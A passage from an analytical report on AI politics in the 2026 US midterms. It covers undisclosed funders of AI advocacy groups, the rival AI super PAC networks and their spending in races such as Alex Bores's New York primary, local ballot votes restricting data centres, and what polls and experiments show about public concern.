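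Political advertising is closer to the California case. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that attack advertisements from an unknown group worked better on average than the same attacks from a candidate. Disclosing the group's donors removed that advantage, leaving the two about equally effective.

Concealing its support for an advocacy group can hurt a company more, if exposed, than disclosing it from the start. In an experiment on corporate front groups, Pfau, Haigh, Sims and colleagues (2007) found that the groups' messages moved opinion in the company's favour, but that exposing them as misleading turned people against the company. OpenAI may have suffered some of this backlash in April, when coverage focused on its emails and hardly mentioned its policies.

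Secrecy also deprives voters of a useful shortcut. In 1988 Californians faced five competing ballot measures on insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters and found that those who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry favoured, voted much like well-informed voters. His evidence comes from a survey rather than an experiment, but it concerns the kind of choice that OpenAI and Common Sense Media nearly put to Californians.

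These studies cover drugs, candidates and insurance, and trust in AI companies may work differently. A pollster could test this by describing the same chatbot law to all respondents and randomly varying whether it is attributed to a parents' coalition, a parents' coalition funded by OpenAI, or OpenAI alone.

### Who is behind the safety groups?

Groups that want stricter AI rules also rely on backers most of their audience could not name. ControlAI has one publicly named funder, Jaan Tallinn, and Public First Action had disclosed only Anthropic by April 2026. Undisclosed money also reaches election campaigns. A Trump supporter who joined Humans First without knowing about its early money from Open Philanthropy might feel much like the child-safety organisers did.

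OpenAI would have to obey the chatbot law it was promoting, and could profit from a weak one. By contrast, most donors to safety groups sell no AI, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and both Tallinn and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, have invested in Anthropic. Supporters have reason to care that even a donor with no financial stake decides which campaigns can afford staff.

Some organisations, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, name their main supporters. In *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, Reed (2026) promoted Common Sense Media's new institute and named Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its funders. A coalition could name its funders in its first email to a potential member, before asking for an endorsement.

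## Super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections

Eight weeks after the Senate voted to let states keep regulating AI, investors and executives who wanted lighter national rules launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million to support friendly politicians and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, followed within months. The two networks spent at least $117 million on the 2026 midterms, based on totals in NDTV Profit, and many of their advertisements never mentioned AI.

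### Two networks with the same structure

Each network has a separate super PAC for each party, so a Republican voter never has to see an advertisement from a committee that also helps Democrats. Each network also has a non-profit arm.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress |
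| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Non-profit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic (about $40 million, to the non-profit); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Aim | One light national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, with states free to pass their own |

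Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the non-profit Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. That restriction has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the non-profit's lobbying and issue advertising, other donors' money becomes available for the super PACs. The public does not know who most of those donors are.

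Leading the Future's income is also hard to establish, because the total it announced is much larger than the total in federal filings. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported. In July a tracker run by Citation Needed, a reader-funded newsletter, showed $75.8 million in federal filings for the network's three super PACs. The larger figure probably included pledges and money for Build American AI, neither of which would appear in those filings. In May the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that the network's super PACs had hidden some of their payments by routing them through shell companies.

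### A model from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied the method of Fairshake, a super PAC whose main backers include the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple as well as Andreessen Horowitz. Vlasto used to be Fairshake's spokesman. Sledge describes the method as building up a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

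Most of the allies the super PACs fund are in no danger of losing. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC spreads fairly small sums across safe seats to reward loyalty and improve its record. By the eve of the 2026 election, crypto super PACs had spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026).

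A super PAC can deter politicians by punishing only one or two of them, provided the others notice. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and claimed credit when he lost. By July 2026 Leading the Future had spent $8 million against Democrats, nearly all of it against a single New York candidate, and nothing against Republicans.

The advertisements can be about whatever moves votes in a district. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) gives examples from both networks. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted President Trump's praise for her. One for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, was about drug companies and local jobs. Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) reports that American Mission presented Chris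 Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and that its closest reference to AI was a mention of investing in technology to "defeat China".

These advertisements made no argument about AI rules, so they gave viewers no reason to change their minds about them. Voting for Gober did not signify support for overriding state laws. Other politicians were the ones meant to learn something about AI policy from the spending.

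Build American AI campaigned on AI itself, paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. In June 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, linked Build American AI to sham accounts. One, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as an AI critic and posted memes promoting violence. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not central to its strategy.

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

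Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. Bores co-wrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat held by Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary was likely to decide who would replace Nadler.

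One of Leading the Future's early advertisements said that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (WKAR, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026). Later advertisements turned to immigration and criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses. Bores said he had left the company over that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir.

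Public First responded by spending even more. On 22 June, the day before the vote, filings showed $8.1 million spent against Bores and $10.8 million spent for him, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. About $2.5 million of the support had been reported in the previous three days. Sledge's later analysis of FEC records put the total at $21.3 million, which leaves about $13.2 million for Bores. About 90,000 people voted in the district's Democratic primary in 2022. At that turnout, the two networks spent about $237 per voter.

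Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who had once worked for Nadler. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). If Leading the Future's money made the difference, it helped to defeat one supporter of AI safety rules in a race that another supporter won.

It is unclear whether the money decided the race. Bores lost even though he had more AI money behind him than against him. The attacks may have been more effective than the praise, or Lasher may have been the stronger candidate. The race had also attracted better-known candidates, including Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson. WKAR reported on the eve of the vote that the many advertisements seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile. If so, Leading the Future may have won him some votes.

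Researchers could have learned more if either network had sent its leaflets to a random half of the district's households and then surveyed both halves, but neither has published such a test.

### What the victory cost

Bores's defeat was the clearest success for Leading the Future, but NDTV Profit reports that it also mobilised AI safety advocates and drew strong criticism from OpenAI's employees. Greg Brockman, who had given $25 million and promised the same again, then told staff that he had no plans to make the second gift because the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

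Leading the Future then spent little on the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance specialists told him the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future instead said it considered primaries a better use of money, because advertising there can make a candidate's name known and influence their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

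Both explanations could be true. Fairshake's method already included spending on primaries and safe seats before the public turned against AI, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of a retreat. A shortage of money does not explain the pattern, because Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in July after sending $10 million to each of its party arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

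The main exception came in the last weeks of the campaign, when two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

### Why the published totals differ

Independent expenditures are payments for advertisements and leaflets that urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate. Super PACs must report them to the FEC within 48 hours, or within 24 hours close to an election. Stan reports that White used these filings to count $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

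NDTV Profit reports higher totals of more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Public First supplied its own figure, which may include issue advertising, staff costs and donations to other committees, such as the $3 million it gave to one supporting Scott Wiener in California. A count limited to House and Senate races also excludes spending on state races, including the election for governor of Florida.

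The same problem affects the New York primary. Press reports often put Public First's spending on Bores at about $15 million, but the FEC records that Sledge analysed support a figure nearer $13 million. The filings are the better source for spending on a federal race, but they understate an organisation's whole political budget because they leave out most of what its non-profit arm does.

### Why 85% and 59% do not measure influence

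On early counts, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress (85%), as did 10 of the 17 Public First backed (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races, including the Mississippi Senate contest, were still undecided, which could change its win rate by about 4 points. With only 17 candidates, one more win would have raised Public First's rate by 6 points.

Two groups could have similar win rates even if neither group's money changed a single vote. Suppose, for example, that candidates in safe seats win 98% of the time and candidates in close seats win half the time.

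| | Group that prefers safe seats | Group that prefers close seats |
|---|---|---|
| Safe seats | 40 | 4 |
| Close seats | 8 | 13 |
| Expected wins | 40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.50 = 43.2 | 4 × 0.98 + 13 × 0.50 = 10.4 |
| Expected win rate | 43.2 / 48 = 90% | 10.4 / 17 = 61% |

A group's influence on who wins depends on how much its money changes each candidate's chances. Raising a safe candidate's chance from 98% to 99% adds a hundredth of a seat on average, and the candidate will almost certainly win. Raising another's from 40% to 50% adds a tenth of a seat, ten times as much, yet that candidate will still lose half the time. The first candidate is therefore the better choice for a group that wants a good win record, but not for one that wants to change Congress.

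Fairshake's results follow this pattern. Its spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or 92%. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to candidates who lost.

Leading the Future also did badly in competitive races. Besides Graham, it supported Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who both lost after receiving more than $500,000 each, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It did better in Florida, where Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it had supported in the primary, beat Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First had supported.

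Public First could point to the House victories of Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law. Its Republican candidates were less successful. Both networks supported Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican, so each would count his result the same way despite wanting opposite policies.

A national swing towards Democrats accounts for much of this. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Any group that supported Republicans in close races was likely to see many of them lose. Carson told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, that Graham's defeat showed "being pro-data center can't help you". But Democrats were gaining across the country, and we can't tell from one surprising result how much Graham's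 support for data centres contributed to her defeat.

Accepting AI money may itself have become a handicap. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) cites one advertisement that attacked Buckhout for the super PAC's support, and counts 136 federal and state races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. The group, which began with money from the Omidyar Network and the Economic Security Project, wants stricter rules for those companies. It argues that because campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, such wide use is "decisive" evidence that the message works. The wide use is good evidence that Democratic strategists believed in the message, but weaker evidence that it won votes, because campaigns copy one another and a message can do well in a test without winning any votes.

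### What experiments show about campaign advertising

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, telephone calls and post. Its best estimate was that these methods had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet shortly before the election rarely changes that. There was less evidence on television and online advertising, on which super PACs spend much of their money.

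In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 real advertisements in 59 survey experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed the share of people intending to vote for the candidate by about 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

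Voters know less about candidates for lower offices, so advertisements can give them more new information. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The average effect on vote choice was a little under 1 percentage point for presidential advertisements and up to about 2 points for other races. Some advertisements worked noticeably better than others, but the usual theories did not predict well which ones would. A network with $100 million can afford to test dozens of advertisements and broadcast the best one widely, whereas a candidate with a small budget usually cannot.

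These studies mostly measured opinions immediately after people had watched an advertisement. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to randomise where and when it ran television advertisements. A week of heavy advertising raised his support by about 5 points, but the effect had mostly disappeared a week later. If advertisements have a similarly brief effect in New York, Public First had good reason to spend so much in the last few days.

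### Why primaries are different

All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters cannot use party labels to choose between them. Many voters know little about any of them, and fewer people vote than in general elections. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures but not in general elections. Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements had no larger effect during the 2016 primaries than during the general election, but those candidates were already famous.

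In a New York primary with 90,000 voters, one percentage point is 900 votes. An advertising campaign that moved one point from Bores to Lasher would have changed the gap between them by 1,800 votes, because one candidate loses what the other gains. That could decide a close primary, but not one with a 10-point gap.

It is more plausible that money decided Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina. She narrowly held off a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, with more than $1.6 million of support from a Public First super PAC. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after a Leading the Future committee advertised for his opponent. The experiments give little reason to think that advertising alone could produce a margin that large.

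### Access and fear

A super PAC can influence legislation without changing any election result if politicians return its donors' calls or avoid bills that might provoke it.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members. The organisation randomly chose whether to mention that the people attending were campaign donors. When it did, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. The donors were ordinary individuals, and the experiment measured meetings rather than votes, but people who finance a network of super PACs are unlikely to get less access.

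Deterrence is harder to observe because it keeps bills from being introduced. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) modelled how an interest group can influence a politician by threatening to fund an opponent. In their model, a threat that works costs the group nothing, so the contributions the public sees account for only a small part of its influence. They predicted that narrow interest groups would give mainly to candidates who were going to win easily, and found that pattern in FEC data. Leading the Future's spending also fits the pattern, but so would the spending of a network that only wanted access or an impressive win rate.

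Letters from state lawmakers objecting to federal bans on state AI laws show little sign of widespread fear of Leading the Future. About 200 lawmakers publicly opposed the network's main aim by signing in 2026, while it was attacking Bores. More had signed in 2025, before the network existed, but the number of signatures varies between letters for many reasons.

Fairshake has not always got its way either. After it helped elect dozens of sympathetic lawmakers in 2024, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. But CNA's *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* reports that in September 2026, while Fairshake was spending heavily on the November election, the Senate voted against advancing the industry's larger bill, the Clarity Act. Brown then won back a seat in the Senate, although crypto super PACs had spent $64 million to stop him. White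 argues that much of these groups' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the November results have reduced it.

Groups that want stricter rules have also begun making threats. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC launched in June 2026, spent heavily against Flint and against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed. Both lost, and the group says it will oppose other candidates backed by the AI industry. Legislators may now have to worry about several wealthy networks instead of one.

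Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing how often state legislators sponsored AI bills before and after Leading the Future named Bores as a target. If fear of the network mattered, sponsorship should have fallen among legislators who planned to run for Congress relative to those who did not.

### Candidates who disagree with their backers

Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida. He then publicly supported state AI regulation, which the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the House candidates who benefited most from the network's spending, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

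A super PAC cannot make an enforceable bargain with a candidate, and after the election it can only offer or withhold support for the next one. It can reduce the risk that a candidate will vote against its wishes by choosing people who already agree with it. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, had introduced a bill aimed at "unleashing AI innovation" before the Leading the Future network spent about $1 million on him, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker*. If he votes as the network hopes, the money will therefore not necessarily be the reason.

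The new Congress will provide a better test if it votes on overriding state AI laws. Researchers could then compare members whom each network supported with members of the same party who held similar views beforehand but received no support. Leading the Future also benefits from the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold, and its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded supporters of regulation about that threshold after the election.

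## Data-centre opposition and the rise in public concern

On the day of the November 2026 midterms, dozens of towns also voted on whether to allow data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Almost all of them chose to restrict them. Residents had started more than half of these votes themselves, and few were talking about superintelligence, so the results may not be as much of a success as they seem for the groups that had spent three years warning about AI.

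### How the opposition grew

Data centres need a lot of electricity, and many need water for cooling. Neighbours fear that they will pay for new power supplies through their bills, and they object to noise and the loss of farmland. Secrecy makes the disputes worse. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously to oppose a $3.6 billion Amazon campus code-named Project Blue (Jordan and Stoll, 2025, *Local Governments are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers*). In Prince George's County, Maryland, more than 20,000 people signed a petition before officials paused new proposals for 180 days.

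Much of the organising began with older environmental campaigns. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces it largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged Elon Musk's xAI over pollution from its site.

Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, found that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, then another $98 billion by June 2025. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reports 16 projects in the first period and 17 in the much shorter second period. Construction was also booming, so there were more projects to oppose. The tracker belongs to 10a Labs, a security firm that sells risk analysis to AI companies, though its author says no client pays for the project.

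### Piqua, Ohio

In late 2025 the city commission of Piqua, Ohio, which has about 20,000 people, approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta on 600 acres of city land. It used an emergency vote to skip the usual three readings, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

The city expected more than 1,000 construction jobs, 100 permanent jobs paying $100,000 on average, and new tax revenue for schools. WHIO-TV's *Protesters voice opposition to Meta data center in Piqua* reported that in August 2026 Meta also pledged $8 million for police and fire services. Residents who opposed the project talked about electricity bills, water and how the commission had treated them. One voter told WVXU, in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026), that "it kind of felt like it was done sneakily".

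A local group, Save Piqua, collected enough signatures to put a city charter amendment and a recall to a vote. The amendment would ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts at their peak, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. The recall covered three of the five commissioners, including the mayor. A member of the group said in WHIO-TV's *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls* (2026) that as many Democrats as Republicans had signed.

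The amendment passed with 67% of the vote, and more than 70% voted to remove the three commissioners. The higher figure suggests that the commission's conduct angered people at least as much as the building did. But voters had to request or collect a separate ballot for the recall, so the angriest may have been more likely to vote in it.

If most residents already disliked the project, Save Piqua got this result mainly by mobilising them, through a petition and then a vote, rather than by changing many minds. Even so, the city says it doesn't know whether the amendment affects Meta's project, which is already under way. Residents will vote on a second charter amendment in February 2027, according to WHIO-TV's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026).

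Nearby Urbana voted to ban data centres above 7.5 megawatts. A developer had already sued the city over earlier restrictions and was offering it $50 million to settle. If Urbana keeps fighting the lawsuit and loses, it could owe more than $100 million.

### Forty-three cities, or forty measures

Bloomberg counted 43 cities that voted to restrict data centres, in a report carried by NDTV Profit. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November, with voters favouring limits in 40. *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion* (Chen, 2026) reported a count for the whole of 2026 by Ballotpedia, an election reference site, in which limits won 46 of 47 votes. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require extra review of large industrial projects.

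About half of the measures were in Ohio. Some were outright bans, while others capped power demand or paused approvals for 180 days. These towns are a poor sample of the country, because a town usually holds such a vote only after opponents have organised. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, says that companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, the industry persuaded few people in these towns despite its spending.

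### Did concern, support or salience rise?

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned. The dates come from Pew Research Center (2026) and the party figures from *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

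| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Nearly all of the rise in public concern happened in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT had been out for about two weeks. The pause letter and the extinction statement were published in those months, but chatbots also arrived in offices and schools. The national figure for concern did not change over the next three years, although campaigners published a bestseller, briefed hundreds of lawmakers and bought advertisements.

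After 2023, concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 points among Republicans, a split that the national figure doesn't show. Rising bills or hacking incidents should have worried both parties, so they don't explain the split well. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI explains it better, since people often adopt the opinions of politicians they trust and reject those of politicians they dislike. Concern also rose more among adults under 30, from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, than among older adults.

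Support for AI rules was already high. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs people and gives them the best arguments from both sides before asking what they favour. In March 2024, 81% wanted a government test before companies could use AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or healthcare. In summer 2025 it was 79%, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support for government audits went from 77% to 78%. Both changes are within the 3-point margin of error, so neither shows a real shift in opinion.

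When 81% of people already support a policy, support has little room to rise, so the survey could easily miss growing enthusiasm. The second round also came before the events of 2026. But support can fall, as it did for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, from 81% to 74% between the same two rounds.

Opposition to local data centres has probably grown, although each available poll asked a different question. Fortune (2025) reported that 44% of Americans in September 2025 said they would welcome one nearby, so at most 56% were opposed. In August 2026, one national survey found 65% opposed and another found 75%, a gap that shows how much the method matters. The NBC exit poll in November found 76% opposed.

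There is less evidence on the issue's salience. After the November 2025 elections, Fortune noted that no exit poll had yet included a question on whether voters had data centres in mind. By 2026 pollsters were asking about the subject, a small sign that it had become more prominent.

### Why 56% called AI a major factor and few put it first

In the 2026 exit poll, 23% of voters said AI and data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor, a total of 56%. This figure does not by itself show that AI decided the election, because voters answered the same question about four other subjects. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reports those results.

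| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| Iran war | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centres | 56% |

AI ranked last of the five issues, with 56% of voters describing it as crucial or major. Voters rated each issue separately, and the five figures add up to 382%, so the average voter described nearly four of the five that way. The question combined AI with data centres, so the 56% includes people who were concerned only about electricity bills.

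Questions that force a choice produce different results. The exit poll also asked voters to choose the country's most important issue from a list of six. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports that 39% chose the economy and 33% the state of democracy. AI was not on the list, so the poll doesn't show how many would have chosen it. Jain's poll from May and June let people pick two issues, and 6% named AI. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), where voters rated 16 issues separately, 44% called AI very important, which placed it eleventh.

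The finding that two-thirds of voters expect AI to do more harm than good is compatible with all of this, because it measures a belief. News organisations' reports of the exit poll also don't confirm one another, because they appear to draw on the same survey. In 2025 the research company SSRS supplied a single voter survey to six news organisations, including NBC, CBS and AP, and the 2026 reports cite samples of the same size, about 80,000.

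An issue that voters rank low can still affect a politician's decisions if nearly everyone who cares about it is on one side. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8% like them for it. A candidate therefore risks more votes by defending a data centre than by opposing one. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but during the campaign he announced a halt to new data-centre permits. He lost to a Democrat who attacked the halt as a sham.

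### An experiment on AI and the environment

Information about AI's environmental harm can change opinions, at least briefly. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy, for example by running buildings more efficiently, while others read that its electricity use rivals that of whole countries. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing. A Canadian public research council helped fund the discussion paper.

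Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows the difference from the control group, in points on those scales.

| Outcome | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
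| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

The control group had no strong view of AI's environmental effects, averaging 8.5, while readers of the negative text averaged about −21. Support for regulation changed less than a fifth as much. It was already at 42 in the control group, and people may have wanted regulation for reasons other than the environment.

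The 5.4-point rise is also uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction in advance, so they used a one-sided test, which gave a P value of 0.027. A conventional two-sided test would give about 0.054, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 11 points. The fall in optimism about humanity is more certain. It is also more interesting for campaigners because the text was about energy, so a complaint about electricity can apparently make people more pessimistic about AI in general. It made no difference whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist, which is a problem for campaigns that rely on eminent names.

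### Sorting out the causes

When people explain their views on data centres, they mention the environment more often than utility costs, although electricity bills are the most popular explanation for the hostility. The August 2026 survey that found 65% opposition asked people to give their reasons in their own words. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% the cost of utilities. However, people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and someone worried about water may be thinking of both the environment and their bills.

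The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Nearly all of the increase came from Democrats, among whom the share rose by 17 points, so it may have the same political cause as their general concern about AI.

About half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third two years earlier, as Tynes notes in *Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise*. Overall concern stayed level while use climbed, so experience has neither reassured the country as a whole nor visibly alarmed it.

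Security incidents may have mattered a great deal in the second half of 2026, but Pew's last survey can't show this because it ended on 28 June, about three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The effect of news coverage is even harder to isolate, because people learn about breaches, layoffs and campaigns from the same newspapers.

Advocates may have contributed to the jump in public concern in 2023, but Pew's figures provide no evidence that they raised overall concern between then and June 2026. They could still have prevented a fall, or persuaded Democrats while Trump was reassuring Republicans. The evidence for their influence is stronger at local level, where some votes would not have happened without petitions from groups such as Save Piqua.

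Researchers could collect better evidence. Pew surveys members of a standing panel, so it could check whether people who started using chatbots between two surveys became more worried than those who did not. Economists could compare towns that a developer chose for a data centre with similar towns that it narrowly rejected. They could also compare households on either side of a boundary between two electricity suppliers when only one supplier had raised its prices. A campaign could run its advertisements in a random half of the country's media markets and survey people in both halves for several months.

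### What others made of the local movement

National groups each attributed the November results to their own concerns. In Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said data centres represented people's fear "about being replaced by AI". The president of Climate Power said the issue was affordability, and the president of the League of Conservation Voters pointed to tax breaks for developers. Each explanation may be right for some voters, but in the August survey none came close to describing most voters.

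The industry responded mainly by offering money to the places affected, as in Meta's pledge to Piqua and the offer to Urbana. Developers' advisers now expect developers to need to offer more. National Law Review recommended early talks with residents and agreements that share the benefits. It also observed that new limits make already approved sites more valuable by reducing competition. Companies that already have data centres could therefore profit from the restrictions.

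Some evidence suggests that local fights over data centres feed wider worries about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose a data centre in their community. Fear of AI could cause this opposition or result from the local fights. Data centres had been an election issue in Georgia, where Democratic senator Jon Ossoff mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech.

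Data-centre limits and AI safety rules have little in common. A 25-megawatt cap in one Ohio city doesn't require anyone to test a model. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expected some projects to move to other states, which would satisfy a resident worried about the local water supply but not someone who wants to stop the training of more powerful systems. Researchers could find out how far the two causes overlap by asking people in Piqua, and in similar towns that never had a data-centre proposal, whether they support safety tests for advanced AI.
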